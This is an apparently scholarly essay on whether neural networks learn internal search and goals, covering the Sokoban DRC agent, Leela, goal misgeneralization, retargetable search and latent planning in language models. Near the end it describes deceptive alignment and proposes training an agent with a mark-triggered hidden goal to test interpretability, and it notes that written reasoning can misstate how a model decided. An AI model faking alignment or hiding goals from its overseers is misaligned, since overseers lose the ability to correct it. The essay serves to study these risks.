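A route of 8 squares with five turns incurs a step penalty of at least 1.8, while a route of 10 squares with two turns can incur as little as 1.4. The DRC's kernels for turning have smaller weights than its kernels for going straight, so routes with many turns are probably at a disadvantage when routes compete. If so, training built part of the step penalty into the weights, and the network can account for the penalty without representing it.

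An idea from Hubinger and colleagues could support the opposite conclusion. They suggest that training may do some of a mesa-optimizer's computation in advance, by giving it a proxy that is easier to pursue than the real objective. Humans, for example, care about food and avoiding pain, so they don't have to work out how each action affects their reproduction. "Connects first" could be such a proxy for taking the fewest steps. The DRC would then be what they call proxy-aligned, meaning it does well in training because its objective and the reward usually go together.

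However, their proxies are mostly things in the world that an agent could seek at the expense of the real objective. For example, a cleaning robot that maximizes how often it sweeps a dusty floor would, given the chance, scatter the dust again to keep sweeping. An early connection between two pieces of a route is an event in the DRC's memory, and nothing suggests that the agent would give up solved levels to produce more such events. The missing penalty is better described as a different way of computing nearly the same preference, one that makes mistakes in unusual situations.

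A better test would use ordinary levels, with nothing written into the memory, where the first route to connect takes more steps than another. If the agent kept choosing the longer route however much time it had to think, the missing penalty would at least affect its behaviour. In a few levels, Bush and colleagues opened a shortcut during play, and the agent sometimes ignored it. This hints at such an effect, but an agent with the right goal might also ignore the shortcut once it had a workable plan.

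The DRC has a second output, which estimates future reward. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the network probably computes this estimate by counting the active squares in its path channels. It therefore seems to use information about the length of its plan to predict reward but not to choose the route, so this estimate is the wrong place to look for the agent's goal.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. The network's estimate of future reward was highest when the agent was at the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on the estimate. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. The part of the network that chose actions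 therefore favoured moving right over staying at the wall, where the estimated reward was highest.

### Retargetable search

An optimizer would be easier to correct if it had a general search procedure and stored its goal separately, because researchers could replace the goal and leave the procedure alone. Such a procedure is called retargetable search. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth proposes using it to align an AI system. Researchers would find the system's search process and its internal concept of what they want it to pursue, then connect the two directly. This would remove the problem of a mesa-objective that differs from the intended one, although people would still have to choose the right target.

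The proposal assumes that such a search process exists, and commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* gave reasons to doubt it. Search is slow without good rules of thumb, and the best rules are often tied to one goal. One commenter imagined changing the goal of the chess engine Stockfish from winning to having as many pawns as possible. Its search procedure would still run, but its rules for judging which moves lead to a win and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Finding equally good rules for the new goal would probably take a new round of learning.

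Wentworth replied that many rules of thumb depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for instance, straight-line distance is a useful estimate of how far away any destination is. Wentworth also expected a capable system to call its search procedure repeatedly with new subproblems, which would favour a procedure that accepts many goals. Another commenter pointed out that this argument doesn't apply to a system that only searches for one thing. Training could build shortcuts for that goal into every part of such a system.

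Much of the DRC's search machinery looks reusable for other goals, even though the DRC had the same goal in every training level. The extension kernels reflect how boxes move, and the negative values at walls reflect where boxes can't go. Neither depends on which square is the target. In Leela, by contrast, the known preferences about material, threats and king safety make sense only for winning at chess. Jenner thought it quite unlikely that Leela has a retargetable search, though the team did not specifically look for one.

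To demonstrate retargetable search, researchers would have to:

1. find a representation of the goal that is separate from the machinery that makes plans;
2. show that the search uses this representation to choose between plans;
3. replace it with another goal, without retraining the network; and
4. check that the network then makes competent plans for the new goal, including in situations where a simple rule would fail.

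In the DRC, researchers could start with the signals that mark targets, removing the mark from a real target and writing one on an empty square. If a route then grew backwards from the empty square and the agent pushed a box there, the search would be retargetable to a new location. This result would be useful but modest, because moving the target in the input image would have the same effect. DT-Net can also connect new pairs of points if someone changes its input.

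It would be much more impressive to give the DRC a new kind of goal, such as lining up the boxes along a wall or keeping them off the targets. The network may have no way to represent such a goal, because its routes run from single boxes to single squares and might not capture how the boxes are positioned relative to each other.

Mini and colleagues call the goal representations in their maze agent "retargetable", but they apply the word to the agent's destination, not to a search process.

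### Wrong goals without search

An agent can pursue the wrong goal whether or not it searches. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent still acts capably in a new environment but gets little reward because it appears to optimize something else. In their CoinRun tests, when the coin was no longer at the end of the level, the agent avoided enemies and obstacles as well as before but generally ignored the coin. If the agent had got stuck instead, that would have been a loss of capability.

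To make this precise, they compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. One is that the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward function $R$, and the other is that it comes from a device $d$, a policy that isn't aiming at anything:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $\eta$ is the plausibility of each reward function or device before the path is observed. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward is low but, on average, the agent explanation is likelier than the device explanation. In a small grid world, the formula gave a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent. It gave 7% for a path that got stuck after the starting position changed.

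This calculation doesn't depend on what happens inside the network, so a policy with the fixed rule "go to the top-right corner, walking around any walls" could count as an agent even if it never compared two routes. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, and that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, drop the comparison between agents and devices. They call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if we can view the behaviour as performing that task well, whether or not the model represents the goal internally or desires to achieve it. A model misgeneralizes if, in a new situation, it has the capabilities for the intended goal but its behaviour fits a different goal.

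A network can act as if it has a goal with little planning. "Goal Misgeneralization" gives an example in which the language model Gopher saw ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown values. In these, the model had to ask the user for each value before answering. When Gopher was then asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. This behaviour fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering, but a search through possible plans would be a strange explanation for it, since copying the pattern of the examples would be enough.

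In another example, an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Shah and colleagues trained one version in games of only 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In longer games, it kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters, and so got fewer apples. A version trained on games of 100 steps did not have this problem, because it had encountered situations without monsters. Greater variety in training also helped in CoinRun, where placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the misgeneralization.

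Wrong goals come from ambiguity in training, which affects both agents that search and agents that don't. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states formally that if a training environment doesn't distinguish between two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one elsewhere. For example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was correct, but it didn't show whether colour or shape mattered.

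A network can also search for plans while pursuing exactly the goal its designers intended. AlphaZero searches by design, and nobody thinks that this gives it a goal other than winning. Hubinger and colleagues, who worry about search combined with unintended goals, concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. Evidence that the DRC plans therefore doesn't show that its goal is wrong, and the agent that ignores the coin may do so without planning.

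### An experiment that would join the two

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with learned models of the world and the reward. If its reward model is biased, improving its world model could lead it to plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

Researchers could test this in Sokoban. Suppose that every target in the training levels has a blue tile beside it, and that blue tiles appear nowhere else. Training would then reward an agent equally for pushing boxes onto targets and for pushing them next to blue tiles. The experiment could go as follows:

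1. Train several DRC agents on these levels and check that they still plan, for example by testing whether they solve more levels with extra thinking steps.
2. Separate the targets from the blue tiles in new levels and see where each agent pushes the boxes.
3. Read the path channels to find out whether the routes grow backwards from targets or from blue tiles.
4. Find the connections through which targets or blue tiles start a route, and change them so that the other feature starts routes instead.

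The last step should leave the agent's representations of targets and blue tiles intact. Otherwise, the edit might only change the target's location in the agent's representation, much like changing the picture. If a small edit redirected complete plans, including long ones the agent had never made, that would be good evidence of a separate, replaceable goal. If researchers could change the destination only by altering a large part of the network, the goal would be spread through the planning machinery.

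Giving the agent extra thinking steps would make the experiment more informative. If the agent had learned to aim for blue tiles, it should move more boxes to them when given more time to think, while its reward stayed low. That result would show planning toward a wrong goal much more directly than either an internal plan or a wrong destination alone.

Existing studies each cover part of this question. Bush and colleagues changed the Sokoban agent's plan but not its goal, since the boxes still had to end up on the targets.

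Other researchers have studied goals through behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measured how well agents that failed at the true goal did at the proxy goal, to check whether they were still capable. For example, in levels with at most three reachable chests, an agent that carried more than three keys was probably putting too much weight on collecting keys. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in over 100 ways and tested each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, to see whether their training could predict what they would pursue. Agents like these would be good candidates for the internal part of the experiment.

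The maze agent studied by Mini and colleagues is the closest attempt so far to show that a network is an optimizer with its own goals, because its training was ambiguous and the researchers found and edited one of its goals. Evidence that the agent plans its route is still missing.

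## What game-playing networks can show about general AI systems

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimization mainly in systems more advanced than any that then existed, and thought that producing it sooner would take an artificial setup. But the Sokoban agent, whose design dates from the same year, was later found to search for box routes with little more than a million parameters. That is a reason to re-examine the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues thought would turn a network into an optimizer. If those conditions explain which game-playing networks search, they may also help predict which general AI systems will.

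### Variety, simplicity and memory

Their main argument concerns variety. Training can prepare a network for a situation by tuning rules of thumb in advance, or by building a search that the network runs when the situation arises. Suppose there are $N$ situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has $P$ bits of optimization to spend, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. A search that contributes $x$ bits in every situation costs $f(x)$ bits to build, and the tuning of rules has to share what is left between the $N$ situations. Each situation then gets

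$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total, and training should favour the $x$ that makes this largest. To see how it behaves, take $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, a cost chosen only for illustration:

| Number of situations | Bits per situation from tuned rules | Bits per situation from search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 200 | 0 | 100 |

In a toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, the best strategy shifts from relying almost entirely on rules of thumb to relying entirely on search as the number of situations grows. They call the model's assumptions questionable, and the game-playing networks point to the one that matters most: varied situations seem to favour search only if no simple rule covers them all. Othello-GPT trained on 20 million random games, but the same few local rules identify the legal moves in every game. DT-Net saw many different mazes, but none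 had loops, so filling in dead ends was enough to solve each one.

This also weakens their suggestion to avoid learned optimization by training many specialised AI services instead of one general system. The Sokoban agent is highly specialised, since it plays only one game, but it still learned to search because the game's levels need very different solutions.

They also expected a preference for simple networks to encourage search, since a search procedure can be a short description of a complicated policy. Listing every turn in a long maze takes more space than describing a general method for finding paths. With a strong enough preference for short descriptions, training on a single maze might therefore produce a network that solves all mazes. Weight-sharing is one source of such a preference, and the Sokoban agent shares weights heavily, using the same filters on every square. Leela has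 about 109 million parameters for a single game, which leaves far more room for stored patterns. The comparison fits the prediction but can't confirm it, because the two networks differ in many other ways.

Memory should also help a network learn to plan, because storing intermediate results lets it compute for longer. The Sokoban agent uses its memory well, though the ResNet results suggest that a network without memory can also form routes. A penalty on computing time should discourage planning, since it favors rules worked out in advance. In Sokoban, each step spent waiting reduces the reward, but the agent learned to pace anyway, so a mild penalty is evidently not enough to prevent planning.

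### Search supplied from outside

Hubinger and colleagues considered attaching a search program to a network as one remedy, since the network would then have less need to learn a search of its own. Leela suggests that this may not always work. Its developers built it to work with MCTS, yet its policy network shows signs of look-ahead even when it plays alone.

This is probably because the policy network is trained to imitate the search's choices. Training only the value head might not avoid the problem, because looking ahead also helps predict who will win. An external search is therefore unlikely to discourage internal look-ahead as long as training rewards the network for anticipating the results.

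### Whether training can get there

Training might never produce a search procedure, even if one would be the best solution. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so it tends to find a complicated algorithm only if partial versions already improve performance. Hubinger and colleagues call this reachability.

Sokoban makes it unusually easy for a network to learn to search. The agent earns a reward for each box it places, even if it fails the level, and easy levels need only short routes. A kernel that extends a route by two or three squares is useful straight away and can later take part in longer routes. An all-or-nothing task with only hard examples would not allow this gradual learning, and experiments on language models now show how much difference it makes.

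Learning to predict people is another possible route to learned optimization, and research on game-playing networks has barely tested it. People plan, so a network that has to predict what they do may need to represent planning, and could then use the same mechanisms for its own choices. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas the networks studied here learned mostly from self-play, rewards or random moves.

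### What games make easy

In chess and Sokoban, researchers know exactly what each move does, and players can see the whole board. A planner therefore never has to keep track of several possible current states or act just to gather information. Each game also has a single goal, whereas a language model can get a new one with every prompt.

Game-playing networks are convenient to study mainly because their activations line up with the board. Jenner and colleagues could guess that information about a rook's future move would be on the squares where the move starts and ends, and Taufeeque and colleagues could label 96 channels by hand. By contrast, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a replacement model with 30 million features, each ideally standing for one concept. The researchers got satisfying insight on about a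 quarter of the prompts they tried.

Ordinary text also has no principal variation. Many continuations are acceptable, so researchers often have no particular future word to look for. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict what three language models would write in general text. Eight tokens ahead (a token is a word or part of one), the probes did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies. Rhyming couplets share some of a game's advantages, because the first line limits how the second can end.

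### A rhyme chosen before the line

Given a first line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model planned the rhyme in advance rather than improvising until the last word and then picking something that rhymed.

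They then intervened in the original model, not just in its replacement. At each token in turn, they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green". Only the intervention at the line break affected the final word. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like" in the middle of the line, and suppressing them changed the wording to suit "habit". In 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting either "rabbit" or "green" as a planned word made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

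The evidence of planning in Claude is in one respect better than the evidence for Leela. When researchers replaced a future word in Claude with a different one, both the ending and the words leading to it changed. Nobody has replaced a future move in Leela and seen the present move change to match. However, the researchers found only one future word in Claude, which is closer to a destination than to a sequence of actions. In chess terms, the model looks ahead, but nobody has shown that it represents the whole line in advance.

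The two candidate words raise the same question as Leela's two lines of play. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the result as some evidence that the model tries out alternatives, in a limited way, before acting. The model keeps two endings available, but there is no sign that it works out what line each would lead to and compares the results. It also may not always plan. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some, and they present their cases as existence proofs.

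### How common this is in other language models

*What's the plan?* and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* both divide planning into two parts. Forward planning creates a representation of a later word, and backward planning uses it to choose the words that lead up to that word.

A language model completing the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an accountant". To write "an" rather than "a", it needs information about the noun to come. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested the Qwen-3 family and found that only models with at least 14 billion parameters did this consistently. Switching off the features for the planned noun made correct uses of "an" less likely. Multiplying those features by five greatly improved the results of models that had got it wrong. There was hardly any effect on "a", presumably because a model can write the more common article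 without planning.

The same models showed little backward planning in couplets, even though the rhyme sound was available to them from the first line. They usually began the second line without having selected a definite ending. Near the end of the line, they attended back to the first line and retrieved the sound they had to match. Steering the larger models towards a new rhyme succeeded up to about 40% of the time, but the words they wrote under steering did not make the new rhyme any easier to complete than the original words did.

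*What's the plan?* (2026) concludes more broadly that implicit planning is universal across models, including small ones. It found that adding a vector at the end of the first line changed both the later rhyme and the words leading up to it. The disagreement may be partly about standards of evidence. The end of the first line includes the word the model has to rhyme with, so the vector could work by changing what the model reads there. A change in the intermediate words is also weaker evidence of planning if it doesn't make the new ending fit better.

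Ma and Rui separated these possibilities by patching the rhyming word and the line break individually. In the largest models of three families, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break. But patching the line break had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because these models kept drawing on the rhyming word itself. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. The most effective patch there changed the ending to the other rhyme in 63% of samples, a figure based on five pairs of prompts with rates from 40% to 90%. This result shows only that the model stores the rhyme at the line break, possibly as a sound rather than a specific word.

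The handover in Gemma depended on several attention heads. Patching any one of them, or the top three together, had no measurable effect, but patching five switched the rhyme in 46% of samples. Cutting a single connection in Leela also often changed little, perhaps because Leela too depends on several connections at once.

Planning can also vary within one model. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* found that Gemma-2-2B switched between planning and improvising on programming problems, sometimes from one token to the next. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common tasks where planning most improves predictions. If so, they differ from the Sokoban agent, whose kernels apply to every level. A general system might have many small planning mechanisms, and researchers who found one would then learn little about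 the rest.

### Alternatives that the model does not choose

A model that compares plans must represent some that it rejects. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed hidden states into short codes and measured how much information the codes shared. They found that models retained information about correct continuations that the models did not write.

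But such information might come straight from the prompt, or from knowing which option the model chose. Sion (2026) ran into this problem in *Before the Choice*, which used a probe to test whether language models represent paths they don't take. In an early version of the test, anyone who could identify the chosen path could work out the answer by elimination. A later version changed an unchosen path while keeping the choice and the representations of the candidates fixed. The probe was then right 52.1% of the time, not distinguishable from guessing. Sion rightly does not conclude that the models represent no alternatives, since the probe may have been too weak to find them.

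Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, had three language models navigate a 5 by 5 grid with hidden obstacles, and trained a probe to read how good each move was from the models' activations. In 34% to 58% of all states tested, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. In less than 2%, the model chose the best move but the probe did not identify it. This resembles the chess puzzles in which Leela finds a winning move internally but plays a different one.

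The resemblance may be partly superficial. The probe learned to predict the distance to the goal on the map revealed so far, and the model's activations also encode that map very accurately. On such a small grid, the probe might be doing some of the evaluation itself. Pushing activations in the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects, which fits this explanation. Luo and colleagues had more success with directions taken from activation changes that occur naturally when the values differ. In a simulated shopping task, a controller that combined the probe with these directions raised one model's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452, so at least some of the information was available for the model to use.

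### Limits within one forward pass

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many steps a model can plan without writing anything down. It used star-shaped graphs, with several equally long branches leading out from a centre. The model sees the connections and a target at the end of one branch, and has to name the first node on the way from the centre to the target. The branches look alike near the centre, so the model must trace the path between the two.

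A small transformer trained from scratch managed three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five. GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model that the researchers could only prompt with examples, reached seven. These figures are generous because a depth counts as reached if a model does detectably better than chance for at least one of the branch counts tested.

Training directly on problems of six, seven or eight steps never got the fine-tuned models above chance, but models trained on five-step problems could then solve some eight-step ones. The models could evidently carry out the longer procedure but could not learn it from long problems alone. This is expected if the obstacle is whether training can reach the procedure, because a partial solution to a six-step problem gets no credit. Other researchers had trained small transformers on a mixture of easy and hard problems, and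 these models planned at least 15 steps ahead.

The architecture's theoretical limit is also much higher. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) constructs a transformer with $k$ layers that can look ahead $1 + 2^{k-3}$ steps. With eight layers, as in the small transformer above, that is 33 steps instead of three. The two results concern different training setups, and the theoretical one depends on carefully chosen examples of written-out search. Still, a low limit in one experiment does not rule out deeper planning. Real training data, like Sokoban levels, contain problems of every difficulty.

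### Plans that a model writes out

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and much of their planning takes place there. Each token becomes part of the input for the next forward pass, so the text works as a memory and gives the model more rounds of computation, rather like the Sokoban agent's thinking steps. When Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained models to write out the path backwards from the target, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

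The model often uses the written steps to work out things it has not already worked out internally. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its hidden states while it was still reasoning. When the task was to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times, the probes' accuracy stayed close to 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then exceeded 90%. On easier questions, the probes could sometimes roughly predict the answer from the start. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) likewise found that signals of future output were much weaker for output further ahead, and that they grew stronger as more of the model's own output accumulated in its context.

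If a model can plan only a few steps internally, it has to write down a complicated scheme, which is good news for people who want to monitor AI systems by reading their reasoning. Yet the text may not describe how the model reached its decision. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. Internally, one pathway had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit.

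A written plan can also be sound even when the model describes the situation incorrectly. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a language model trained on a board game wrote that its move would force the opponent to block and so lead to a win. The move was optimal, but the model had misdescribed the pieces on the board. According to the paper, this is more consistent with exploiting features of the prompt than with searching from an accurate internal board. Written look-ahead needs the same scrutiny as a decoded plan, because either can accompany a decision without producing it.

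### Why in-context mesa-optimization is a different claim

The term "mesa-optimization" also appears in research on how transformers learn from examples in their input. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers to predict number sequences, each produced by a different hidden rule. They argued that the trained networks use something close to gradient descent within the forward pass to fit the rule to the sequence so far.

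A small example shows what this means. Suppose the input contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the network has to predict the partner of 3. It could use the rule $y = wx$ and choose $w$ to minimize the squared error

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (y_i - w x_i)^2.$$

Starting from $w = 0$, one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives $w = \eta \sum_i x_i y_i$. With $\eta = 0.2$, this is $0.2 \times (2 + 8) = 2$, so the prediction is 6. For a new input $x$, the whole calculation is

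$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x),$$

which is a sum over earlier examples, weighted by how well each one matches the new input. A simplified attention layer can compute exactly this.

Such a network might technically meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since it searches for a good option according to an objective. But the options are settings of a small internal predictor, and the objective is to fit numbers that have already appeared. The network doesn't evaluate the consequences of different actions, and its objective doesn't concern the world beyond the sequence. Its internal objective is also close to its training objective, because both reward accurate prediction.

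The Sokoban agent raises the more worrying possibility that a network might choose actions based on whether they lead to a goal its designers did not intend. Evidence of in-context regression, however strong, neither supports nor undermines that possibility, because a language model could have either ability without the other.

### Narrow systems as testbeds

One argument for studying game networks is that they let researchers examine learned planning safely, before it becomes dangerous in more general systems. A Sokoban agent can't cause harm outside its grid, and it is small enough for researchers to retrain, edit and break as often as they need.

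The most valuable results from game-playing networks so far are existence proofs. The Sokoban agent learned to search, which shows that ordinary training can produce search. Researchers can also compute a good solution to a level, so they can tell whether the agent has the wrong plan, a good plan it fails to follow, or no plan. These cases can be very hard to distinguish in an open-ended conversation.

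Research on games has also exposed weaknesses in interpretability methods. In Sokoban, probes picked up activity that merely correlated with the plan, and editing the relevant channels directly worked better. Luo and colleagues found a similar problem in language models, where the best direction for reading a value is a poor one for changing behaviour. Ma and Rui, who cite the chess and Othello work as motivation, likewise found that a probe's success often doesn't show whether the model uses the information. The game research gave reason to expect both results.

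The word "before" in the argument is already somewhat out of date, because general systems now show planning too. Game networks still offer a clearer view of it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* studied short phrases and couplets partly because the available models struggled with more complex planning tasks, and it calls monitoring such planning a significant technical challenge.

The case against relying on narrow systems is strongest for the risks that matter most to safety, such as deceptive alignment. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, describes this as the behaviour of a model that has its own objective and understands that it is being trained. Such a model can act as if it were aligned so that training does not change its objective. A Sokoban agent has no goal beyond placing its boxes, no concept of training and nobody to deceive. Researchers who look inside it for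 a harmful objective will find none, but this does not show whether more general systems have one.

Let $H$ be the hypothesis that advanced general systems tend to develop deceptive objectives, and $E$ the finding that game networks have none. We would expect $E$ whether or not $H$ is true, so

$$\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} \approx 1,$$

and the finding should hardly change anyone's confidence in $H$. The existence proofs do not have this problem. If a small network can learn to search, that does tell us something about what larger ones can learn.

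The interpretability methods have worked on game-playing networks that had no incentive to hide anything. A deceptive system would be a harder test. Barez and colleagues argue that ordinary behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, but they say it is unclear whether current interpretability methods are sufficient to address it.

Researchers could close part of this gap by building the missing features into a game. For example, they could train a Sokoban agent to push boxes onto targets when a small mark appears on the board, and into corners when it doesn't. A second team, who saw only levels with the mark, would then try to find the other goal from the agent's activations and weights. This would test whether the methods can find a goal that never appears in the behaviour the team can observe. It would not test them against a system that works out for itself when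 someone is watching, because the agent would only react to the mark.
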